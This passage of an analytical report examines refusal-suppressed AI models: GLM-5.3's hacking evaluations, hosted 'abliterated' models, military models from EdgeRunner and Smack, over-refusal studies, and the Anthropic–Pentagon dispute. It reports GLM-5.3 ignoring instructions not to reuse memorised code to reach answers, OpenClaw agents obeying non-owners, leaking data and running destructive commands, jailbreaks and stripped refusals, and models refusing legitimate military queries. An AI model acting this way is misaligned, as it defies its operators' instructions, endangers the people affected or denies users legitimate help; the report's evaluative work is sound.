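The damage such a customer could do depends on the underlying model, GLM-5.3. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the lab Z.ai said in August that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower than Western models on other security and coding tests.

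In an assessment published on 17 September, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, judged GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had rated the previous version's hacking skills level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February.

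Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published their own tests on 29 September, comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had first shared through Project Glasswing. Vonk (2026) reports the results in *Open weights, no brakes*. One test, ExploitBench, gave each model a known bug in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, to turn into a complete working exploit. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the other test, the models had to take full control of how a program runs, across 100 tasks drawn from open-source software. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero.

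Both models failed most of the tasks. The differences between them are too small to show that either is better, so "nearly as good as Mythos Preview" is a fair summary of these two tests.

A less formal trial is perhaps more worrying. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 look for bugs in a copy of a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. But an expert chose the target and could recognise a good result, so a beginner might have achieved much less with the same effort.

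The Anthropic team also tried to get past GLM-5.3's own safeguards. Simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. A customer who reads that the cheaper rival is dangerous and poorly guarded may stay with Claude. The comparison of safeguards warrants the most caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks and knows its own defences. The capability finding has more support from evaluators that don't sell a rival model.

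One of these, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out a series of dependent steps and recover when something failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of the scenarios at least once. In those three it moved from one compromised application to internal services, coordinated work across several machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Irregular had not seen a stronger result from an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

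Another evaluation, released by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October, found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Irregular found that memorisation may have inflated some scores. In a separate test, it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Recalling the original code had helped GLM-5.3 in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. CyberGym also uses known vulnerabilities, so memorisation may have raised Z.ai's 84.5% as well. When Irregular told the model not to reproduce memorised code, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer. That should worry Abliteration.ai's legitimate customers in particular. A penetration tester has permission to attack only certain machines,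 and a model that ignores restrictions to get a result could cause the tester to break the law.

Irregular tested the model as Z.ai released it, with its refusals intact, and the model refused none of the 13 attack scenarios. This complicates the case against Abliteration.ai, because if the original already helps with most offensive work, suppressing its refusals adds less to an attacker's abilities than the marketing implies. The firm mainly adds fewer interruptions and hosting, so that customers don't need powerful computers. If the alteration leaves the model's reasoning and coding unchanged, as the firm says, the evaluations should apply to its product too.

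### The criticism from Washington

Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the August launch alarming. He objected that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation", and that American technology was helping to develop and run such models. Wright called the product reckless and noted that the federal government's voluntary scheme for checking new models exempts open-source ones. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor quoted in the same article, expected a "grey market" of firms selling jailbroken versions of mainstream models.

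The firm's defence about misclassified work doesn't fully answer this objection. McGuire could accept that every trust-and-safety team on the firm's list has a good reason to buy and still object that the firm sells to people who aren't on the list. To show that its buyers match the ones it describes in its advertisements, the firm would have to do some vetting, which would make the service slower and less private, and so less attractive to the buyers it wants.

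A market like the one Amahadeen predicted had formed by late October. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* offers a single connection to several providers' altered versions of GLM-5.3, and to an altered model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. If one provider fails, the router can switch to another. An attacker whom Abliteration.ai suspended could therefore look for a similar model elsewhere.

### Does refusing only move the demand?

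The broader argument is that refusals don't prevent harm, because anyone a lab turns away will get the same help elsewhere. A column in Lawfare comes close to this, calling the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommending that governments put more effort into securing computer systems and less into guardrails. Both a lab that wants to refuse less and a vendor of models that don't refuse might use the argument to justify what they do.

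It needs four things to be true. The customer must still want the help after being refused. There must be a substitute that works about as well. The customer must find and use it. The customer must also do as much harm with the substitute as with the original.

The first is plausible for a determined criminal but less so for someone acting on impulse. A teenager who asks a chatbot how to break into a school's network may give up after one refusal. The evidence on the others is mixed.

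Suppose a lab refuses 100 customers, 4 who intend harm and 96 who have legitimate work. The table shows how the effect of these refusals depends on the share of each group that finds a substitute.

| Harmful customers who find a substitute | Legitimate customers who find one | Harmful customers stopped | Legitimate customers left without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 96 of 96 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 72 of 96 | 1 | 24 |
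| 1 of 4 | 72 of 96 | 3 | 24 |
| 4 of 4 | 48 of 96 | 0 | 48 |

The argument assumes that all four harmful customers find a substitute, as they do in the first and last rows. The last row is the worst outcome for the lab. It is plausible because criminals may search harder than a hospital's security team, which needs its lawyers to approve a new supplier.

Customers who find a substitute may also do less harm with it. Suppose each of the four harmful customers would succeed half the time with the lab's model and 40% of the time with the substitute. Without refusals, they would carry out two successful attacks on average. If refusals lead three of them to use the substitute and the fourth to give up, the average falls to 1.2. The customer who gave up accounts for 0.5 of the reduction, and the weaker tool accounts for the other 0.3. So refusals can prevent harm even when most harmful customers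 go elsewhere.

Substitutes are plentiful. In May, NPR reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered to suppress refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. There is some anecdotal evidence that dangerous people look for them. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for a free tool that removes refusals. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. These anecdotes don't show how many others tried and failed.

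Cost stops very few people now. An attacker can pay Abliteration.ai $20 or, by Vonk's account, spend about $1,200 to alter GLM-5.3 independently and then find computers to run it on. Either sum is trivial to a gang that extorts companies. Unaltered models were getting cheaper too. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of its American rivals.

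The $20 hosted service removes the need for hardware and technical skill, so it probably raises the share of harmful customers who find a substitute. If two of the four would have managed to run a downloaded model, and all four can open an account, the vendor has helped two more people. It can't excuse helping those two by saying they would have got the help anyway.

Skill still limits what people can do with the model. GLM-5.3 failed 10 of Irregular's 13 scenarios every time, and an experienced attacker who can take over when it gets stuck will get more out of it than a novice. But Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that established criminals already have markets for stolen access and attack tools, and that no single task holds most of them back. A private model that helps with many tasks at once could still change their work a great deal.

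The best reason to think that restricting models works is that it delays attackers. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, matched closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. A lab that restricts its best model therefore keeps that level of ability away from most attackers for about half a year, and defenders can use the time. The organisations in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before GLM-5.3 arrived. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and the gap is narrowing, but an attacker who starts in September faces somewhat better defences than one who starts in April.

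Refusals may reduce the number of attacks but make the remaining ones harder to investigate. A criminal who uses Claude leaves prompts that Anthropic may be able to read and an account it can close. If a refusal sends the criminal to Abliteration.ai, the prompts disappear but a payment record remains. If the criminal runs a downloaded model at home, no company has any record.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully encourage a user who proposes to build a bomb. He was more worried about that encouragement than about the instructions they give, especially for people with few other social contacts.

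Vendors can make this argument more strongly now that other sellers have entered the market. Abliteration.ai could say that if it closed tomorrow, its customers would move to another provider on the AllModels router, and it would probably be right about most of them. But every provider on the router could say the same, and each might be right, even if all of them leaving together would change a lot. This makes McGuire's complaint about missing regulation more sensible, since a rule could apply to every American host at once, though it would not cover foreign hosts or copies that people have already downloaded.

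Trusted access could also weaken the vendor's position by raising the share of its potential customers who intend harm. If 80 of the 96 legitimate customers in the invented group of 100 passed a lab's checks and went back to using its models, the vendor would be left with 20 potential customers, and the 4 who intend harm would make up a fifth of them instead of a twenty-fifth. As the labs get better at serving honest security workers, it becomes harder for a firm like Abliteration.ai to justify selling without its own checks.

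## EdgeRunner AI and Smack Technologies: models built for soldiers

Like Abliteration.ai, EdgeRunner AI has altered an open-weight model to refuse less, but the company knows far more about its users. It builds models for the American armed forces, which vet their own people before giving them sensitive systems. Smack Technologies sells to the same forces, though refusals are a small part of its pitch. Veterans founded both firms.

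### Why general models disappoint soldiers

A soldier's ordinary questions can look alarming because war is violent and troops study terrorist tactics to defend against them. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026), a team at EdgeRunner argues that safety training therefore often works against military users. An engineer who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs can look just like an insurgent, as Hugging Face's staff looked like attackers.

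Most leading models also run only in data centres. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) points out that an enemy can destroy the data centre or cut the link to it, and that security rules keep classified data off public networks even in peacetime. People outside the two firms describe the same difficulty. The US command for the Indo-Pacific is based in Hawaii, 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). A technical chief for special operations there worked with Amazon's cloud business on small clusters of computers that could serve a battalion. They concluded that AI tools could run on little power and still be useful in the field.

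OpenAI presents the same dependence as a safeguard. When it agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, its national security lead, Katrina Mulligan, said the contract allowed access only through the cloud. She argued that OpenAI's models therefore could not be built into autonomous weapons, which need a model on board. Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI* reports her argument alongside complaints from startup founders who want the opposite. A vendor that puts a model on a soldier's laptop gives up the protection OpenAI was counting on.

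General models are also trained on relatively little text about military work. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how Army analysts used a small open model to summarise documents on classified networks during a large exercise. The model did well except when the text was full of Army jargon and descriptions of equipment. Andy Markoff, who runs Smack, has the more basic objection that "there is no training set for World War Three". He told Defense One that models like Claude can't work out which munitions must be where, and when, for a strike to succeed.

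Some critics add that chatbots flatter their users and sound sure of themselves when they shouldn't. Military training data wouldn't necessarily cure that.

### EdgeRunner's models and customers

EdgeRunner further trains open-weight models on military material. Its best-documented model, EdgeRunner 20B, began as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Another, EdgeRunner Medium, is based on Mistral Small 3.2.

To make the training data for EdgeRunner 20B, EdgeRunner AI had one language model summarise each military document and another write questions and answers from it. A third model approved, corrected or discarded each pair, which left 1.6 million records. The finished model runs on the user's own machine with no internet connection.

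FitzGerald and colleagues compared EdgeRunner's model with GPT-5, then among the best models available, on four sets of military questions at three levels of reasoning effort. EdgeRunner's model did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons, significantly worse in two, and tied in the other seven.

The paper calls this parity, but a small test can produce a tie even when one model is worse. The cybersecurity set had only 142 questions. At medium effort, EdgeRunner's model made 39% more errors on it than GPT-5, but the uncertainty was wide enough for this to count as a tie. EdgeRunner generated the other three sets with a version of the process it had used to produce its training data, although it removed close matches and had Army officers check the questions. The results still show that a model small enough for a laptop can be useful on narrow military subjects.

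EdgeRunner developed its latest model in partnership with the Army. The Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began prototyping a chatbot called CamoGPT in 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2026). An engineer on that team, quoted in the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE*, wanted a model that knew Army acronyms and doctrine, but said the team only hosted models trained by companies like Meta, Google and Mistral. EdgeRunner supplied the training for EdgeRunner-Camo, which it and the center announced on 18 August 2026. The model cut errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests, according to IC News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The partners wrote those tests themselves, and the 37% is presumably the best result of the six.

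They drew on 1.4 million CamoGPT conversations containing 17.7 million messages, 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026) reports. Before training, they removed personal information, questions unrelated to military work and questions a model could answer only by looking something up.

EdgeRunner had raised $17.5 million by May 2025, including $12 million in a round led by Madrona Ventures, according to EdgeIR's *EdgeRunner AI lands $17.5M to build air-gapped LLMs for offline edge AI*. It has since taken on various military work, much of it exploratory. In October 2025 it announced research agreements with the Army and Air Force laboratories. In April 2026 it won a six-month, fixed-price contract to help the Space Force buy equipment faster (EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force to Develop Domain-Specific AI Agents*). In June the Navy cleared its software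 to handle secret data, which opens the way to its use in disconnected and contested settings, according to HSToday's *U.S. Navy Approves EdgeRunner AI for Sensitive Military Ops*.

### Smack's planning software

Smack's main product, Omega, is a planning tool rather than a chatbot. It helps Marine Corps staff plan "fires", which means deciding what to strike, with what, and in what order. A second product, Alpha, is a screen worn on the forearm, meant to replace the whiteboards troops strap there.

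Smack says it builds its own models, and Markoff's accounts of them mention no open-weight base. Smack trains them with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a score and gradually learns which actions score well. Markoff explained the process in Cerebral Valley's *Smack is Building the First Defense AI Lab for Decision Dominance*. Smack's simulator combines the physics of aircraft, sensors and weapons with tactics drawn from interviews with experienced officers. Modelling everything from physics alone would take too much computing, so Smack relies on the officers' knowledge for the rest. The officers then watch a simulated battle frame by frame and mark what would never happen. Once they are satisfied, Smack generates thousands of variations for the model to learn from.

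At the time of that interview, Smack was helping the Marine Corps plan one to three months ahead, the Air Force plan one to four days ahead, and the Navy react to events as they happened. Markoff says planning a wave of strikes across a large theatre now takes three to four days and should take minutes or seconds.

Smack has raised more than $90 million, according to Pulse 2.0's *Smack Raises $61 Million Series B*. It announced $32 million in March 2026 and $61 million in August. The Star's *Pentagon pressure drives Smack’s funding round* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes some of the demand for Smack's products to the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in March, after which the Marine Corps and Navy pressed Smack to speed up production. In July Smack announced prototyping contracts with the Joint Fires Network and the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, together worth "more than seven figures".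 It had already listed contracts with both in March, so the business announced in July may not have been entirely new. By August Smack was aiming to build 10 to 20 Alpha prototypes within six months. It had grown from 19 employees in April to 51, according to The Next Web's *Smack Technologies raises $61m* (2026).

The services came to Smack largely because they feared depending on one supplier and because Omega does work that chatbots do badly. A more compliant Claude would have solved neither problem. It might have taken some of EdgeRunner's business, but EdgeRunner would have kept the customers who need a model that works offline.

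General models are also becoming more widely available to the military. On 1 May the Pentagon announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). A staff officer at a headquarters with good network access therefore has less reason to choose a small vendor than a submarine crew does.

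### EdgeRunner's test of refusals

In March 2026 EdgeRunner published its study of how often models refuse military questions. Army veterans, led by one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 queries without using AI. The firm asked them for realistic, common questions that a model might classify as unsafe. It then tested 31 public models and three of its own military models on the queries.

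FitzGerald and colleagues sorted the replies in two steps. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model judged whether the reply refused on safety or policy grounds, deflected by changing the subject or offering only generalities, or showed a lack of knowledge. Blank replies were counted separately, because they probably came from a provider's filters rather than the model. Everything else counted as an answer. Three judging models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, so the choice of judge made little difference.

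The table turns the study's percentages into approximate counts out of 221. Because of rounding, some rows add up to 220 or 222.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank, or lacked the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 147 (66.7%) | 57 | 14 | 3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 103 (46.6%) | 74 | 14 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94 (42.4%) | 121 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87 (39.2%) | 100 | 28 | 6 |
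| GPT 5.2 | 9 (4.2%) | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7 (3.0%) | 214 | 0 | 0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 4 (1.8%) | 217 | 0 | 0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 7 (3.0%) | 214 | 1 | 0 |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 141 (63.7%) | 75 | 5 | 1 |
| EdgeRunner 20B, altered | 154 (69.5%) | 64 | 3 | 0 |

Training on 1.6 million military records increased EdgeRunner 20B's knowledge of the military, but the model answered no more of the queries than its base model, gpt-oss-20b. EdgeRunner Medium, which is based on a Mistral model, answered 141. A vendor's choice of base model can therefore affect how many military queries its product answers more than the military training it adds.

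Labs differ widely too. OpenAI's models refused nearly everything, while Anthropic's, despite the company's reputation for caution, answered a good deal more. About 28 of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's replies were blank. If filters caused them, Anthropic could fix that for a military customer without retraining the model. Reasoning may also have made Grok 4.1 Fast more cautious, since it answered 58.1% of the queries with its reasoning mode off and 16.6% with it on.

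EdgeRunner then altered its 20B model to suppress refusals, and the share of queries it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores on ten other sets of military questions fell by about 2% on average. The altered model still refused 64 of the queries. Stronger alterations raised the answer rate to 93% but cut scores on the other military questions by about 14%, and by more than 20% on questions about personnel matters and the C-130 transport aircraft. The study calls losses that large unacceptable. It treats alteration as a stopgap and recommends training military models without this kind of safety data from the start.

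EdgeRunner's study also found that a public reduced-refusal version of Google's Gemma 3 12B did 12.3% worse on general tests than the original. This raises some doubt about Abliteration.ai's statement that suppressing refusals leaves its model's abilities unchanged. GLM-5.3 is a different and much larger model, so its losses could be smaller, but a customer would be wise to measure them.

### How much the study proves

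EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in its findings because it sells models meant to fix the problem it measured. The 221 queries are private. Any US service member or civil servant can ask to audit them, but other outsiders can't judge whether they are all as legitimate and common as the firm says.

The more serious limitation is that the veterans chose queries likely to provoke a refusal. If a soldier asks a model 100 questions in a week and it refuses only the two that resemble those in the test, it has refused 2% of the week's questions. The study discloses how the queries were chosen, but others have repeated its numbers without that explanation. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) said that agents built on well-known models reject military commands "some 98 percent of the time". That figure is for one model, Nova 2 Lite, on the veterans' questions. The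 middle-ranking public model, Qwen 3 32B, refused 64.6% of them.

Researchers at Virginia Tech got almost the opposite result when they asked 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR 2025*). The most any model refused was nine questions, or 1.7%. GPT-5 Mini refused none, though it had refused about 209 of EdgeRunner's 221 queries.

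The two tests selected their questions in opposite ways. The Virginia Tech researchers reviewed theirs to avoid violent content, so that keywords wouldn't trigger filters. Their questions were also multiple choice, which gives a model less reason to refuse than a request to explain how to do something. A model might identify the rule on civilian casualties and still decline to help plan an ambush. The refusal rate in everyday military use probably falls somewhere between the two results, but the tests don't establish where.

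The Army could get a better estimate by counting the refusals in a random sample of the CamoGPT records, which contain 1.4 million real conversations with soldiers. EdgeRunner has worked with those records, so it may be able to replace its most quoted number with a more useful one.

The study didn't check whether answers were correct, so a model that gave a medic the wrong dose would score the same as one that gave the right dose. A vague reply would also count as an answer if it contained none of the phrases the program searched for. This matters because a soldier who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, and because the heavily altered versions of EdgeRunner 20B answered more queries but made more mistakes on other military questions.

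The results are for the ordinary commercial versions of models that were current in early 2026. A lab can loosen its filters for a government customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released newer models since then, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5, so the ranking may well have changed.

### What takes the place of refusal

A model that no longer refuses unacceptable requests needs other safeguards, and EdgeRunner depends first on limiting who can use its products. EdgeRunner AI (2025) offered its test version free to Defense Department users, who needed a government email address to sign up. That is a much stronger check than Abliteration.ai's payment card requirement, because an employer has investigated the user and can discipline them. It still doesn't stop an insider, such as a soldier who wants help with a bomb for private reasons.

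The study recommends protecting military models with the best available security and keeping them away from children and other vulnerable people. Both are harder when the product runs on laptops and phones. EdgeRunner can't cut off a stolen device that never connects to the internet, and it can't see what anyone asks the model. The software keeps logs that users can export, so a unit could review them if ordered to.

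EdgeRunner calls EdgeRunner-Camo an open-weight model, but says it plans to put the model in its own platform and other systems open to national security partners. Releasing the weights to everyone would remove the protection that closed distribution provides.

FitzGerald and colleagues say a military model can and should keep many of its limits, on matters such as harassment, sexual material and personal information, and lose only the ones that obstruct a mission. But when they suppressed EdgeRunner 20B's refusals about war, they evidently weakened its refusals about other things too. A nearly unchanged version of the model refused 95% of a set of harmful requests unrelated to the military, while the version that answered 69.5% of the veterans' queries refused 57%. This result supports their case for training a model differently from the start. They don't say whether EdgeRunner supplies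 the altered version to troops.

Military law provides another check. Rules of engagement tell troops when and how they may use force, and commanders can be held responsible for unlawful acts that they order or knowingly fail to prevent. On this view, soldiers and commanders who know the situation should decide what is lawful, and a model with no view of the battlefield should give them the information they ask for.

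That is a reasonable division of labour when the people know the law and the model describes it correctly. In the Virginia Tech test, the best models chose the right rule about 95% of the time. Mistral 7B, which is small enough for a field device, did so 81% of the time. Even strong models did worse on the treatment of detainees and on moral reasoning. EdgeRunner's papers describe tests on infantry work, medicine, cybersecurity, logistics and vehicle maintenance, but no test set devoted to the law of war, so the firm discloses less about whether its models' advice is lawful than about how well they perform in these subjects.

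Johns and colleagues propose a different replacement for refusal. A separate program would check each answer against military rules and send doubtful ones to a human. They would also train models to decline unlawful requests while answering lawful ones. EdgeRunner's goal of zero refusals applies to legitimate queries, so the two positions could be compatible, but someone has to define "legitimate". Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, while a model trained never to refuse a military user would comply even with clearly unlawful requests.

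Agents are riskier than models that only answer questions, because they can also act. EdgeRunner's WarClaw, released in April 2026, searches databases, interprets intelligence reports and drafts briefings. Tyler Saltsman, the firm's founder, told Defense One that WarClaw can't adopt its own strategy without the operator's permission, and that people can audit what it does. EdgeRunner AI's *EdgeRunner Releases “WarClaw” for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge* describes it as a "hardened" product based on the public OpenClaw software. In March, academic researchers had found that agents running on OpenClaw obeyed people who weren't their owners, leaked sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Those agents used Claude or Kimi, so the results don't apply directly to WarClaw, but the Pentagon would need to see it pass the same tests before relying on the claim that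 it is hardened. The Navy's clearance to handle secret data is mainly a judgement about information security, so it wouldn't replace those tests.

As a safeguard, Smack insists that a person stay in the loop: Omega produces options, and a commander chooses among them. The Next Web raises the worry that approval could become a formality when the software works faster than anyone can check it. If Omega produced a plan with 200 strikes and the commander had ten minutes to approve it, that would leave three seconds for each strike. The officers who review Smack's training scenarios can remove unrealistic tactics beforehand, but they can't check a target that first appears during a battle. The commander would need to know how often Omega misidentifies such targets and how often its repaired plans break the rules of engagement, but Smack's public descriptions of how it trains its models don't include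 those figures.

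## Palantir, Claude and the Pentagon: a lab's terms inside a contractor's product

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic, which led the Marine Corps and Navy to press Smack for faster production, began over two restrictions in Anthropic's usage policy. The military used Claude largely inside products that other companies ran, including the contractor Palantir's data-analysis software. Anthropic wanted its restrictions to apply there too, so the dispute is a good test of whether a lab can bind its customers' customers.

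### What Palantir had to pass on

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. Those two companies operated the secure software and cloud services, and Anthropic supplied the model, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Until the dispute, few other language models were approved for those networks.

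The Pentagon expanded its use of Claude in March 2025, when it began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, again through partners' platforms. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon also signed a direct agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million over two years.

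The partners agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without human involvement.

Judge Lin doesn't quote Palantir's contract, so the exact wording of the conditions Palantir had to impose on the Pentagon, known as flow-down terms, is unclear. Still, Pentagon officials treated Anthropic's terms as relevant to their own conduct. In a memo of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, defended one use of Claude as "clearly permitted" under the terms of Anthropic's contract with "our Prime contractor".

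Neither of the courts that later heard the dispute had to decide what would happen if an officer ignored the two prohibitions. Anthropic's clearest legal claim would probably have been against Palantir, because the two companies had a contract. Palantir would then have had to choose between confronting an important customer and risking its supply of Claude. A flow-down term depends on the contractor's willingness to enforce it, and a contractor has little reason to enforce one against the Pentagon.

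Anthropic's limits had already caused friction elsewhere in the government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Judge Lin wrote in her order that Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and she found no evidence that the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

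According to news reports in September 2025, Anthropic turned down requests from some federal law enforcement contractors because it would not make an exception to its limits on domestic surveillance. A more permissive model could help the CDC, whose work Anthropic was happy to support, but it would not have helped these contractors, because Anthropic objected to the purpose of their work.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

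In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial chatbots. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and wanted a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

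On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to every contract through which the Pentagon buys AI services, instructing officials to include "any lawful use" language.

Such a clause matters most where the law permits something the lab would forbid. American agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. Under an "any lawful use" contract, an agency could have a model combine those records into profiles of millions of Americans, unless another law prevented it. Doing so would breach Anthropic's terms. Anthropic argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address.

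Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because of reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet dependable enough for this use, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Better models might eventually resolve that objection, but they would make the surveillance problem worse.

The Pentagon also had a serious argument, that elected leaders and the officers they appoint are responsible for military decisions and must know their equipment will be available. Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a similar argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor reserving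 control over lawful military uses of a system the military depends on. Thayer also filed a brief supporting the government.

As an example of the problem, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to either prohibition. An officer facing an incoming attack would have little time to wait for an answer. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But if only the vendor can grant exceptions to that policy, it has a say in any operation that needs one.

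Anthropic's restrictions do not seem to have worried the Pentagon before these talks. While the restrictions were in force, the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### The question about the Maduro raid

In his memo, Michael also accused Anthropic's leadership of questioning how the military had used Claude "during a time of active military operations". He later said in a statement to the court that an Anthropic executive had raised the matter with a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin's order doesn't name the company or the operation, but news reports identified them as Palantir and the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela.

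Anthropic says it never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took any action against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to the use in question, and the government doesn't dispute that he said so. The court record doesn't establish what the executive was worried about. It could have been whether the operation was legal or whether Claude was good enough for the task. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

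Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so asking a contractor was one of the few ways to check whether customers were following its policy. If the Pentagon treats such questions as a sign of hostility, a lab has even less chance of learning about a breach. But a commander has reason to dislike a supplier asking about a secret raid. A contractor that expects such questions might hesitate before the next operation, even if the lab never asks it to stop.

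### How the Pentagon cut Anthropic off

At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are in tension, because the label implies that Claude endangers national security, while using the Act implies that national security depends on it.

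Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. Hegseth ordered his department to apply the label and announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the ban would have prevented a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

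Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next day, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft of a contract, "I think we are very close here." That week the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. He also told officials to write the restriction into current and future contracts.

The Pentagon's ban was also a flow-down term, and it worked much better than Anthropic's. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in fear or confusion. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military. The risk of losing the Pentagon as a customer was enough to make these companies reconsider using Claude before they had seen a court test the ban, whereas Anthropic had to rely on contractors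 to enforce its terms against the Pentagon.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that Hegseth had applied the label under two different laws, and it had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. A ruling against one therefore didn't cancel the other. The appeals court in Washington was not reviewing Judge Lin's decision, since appeals from her court go to a different appeals court.

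| | Judge Lin's court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
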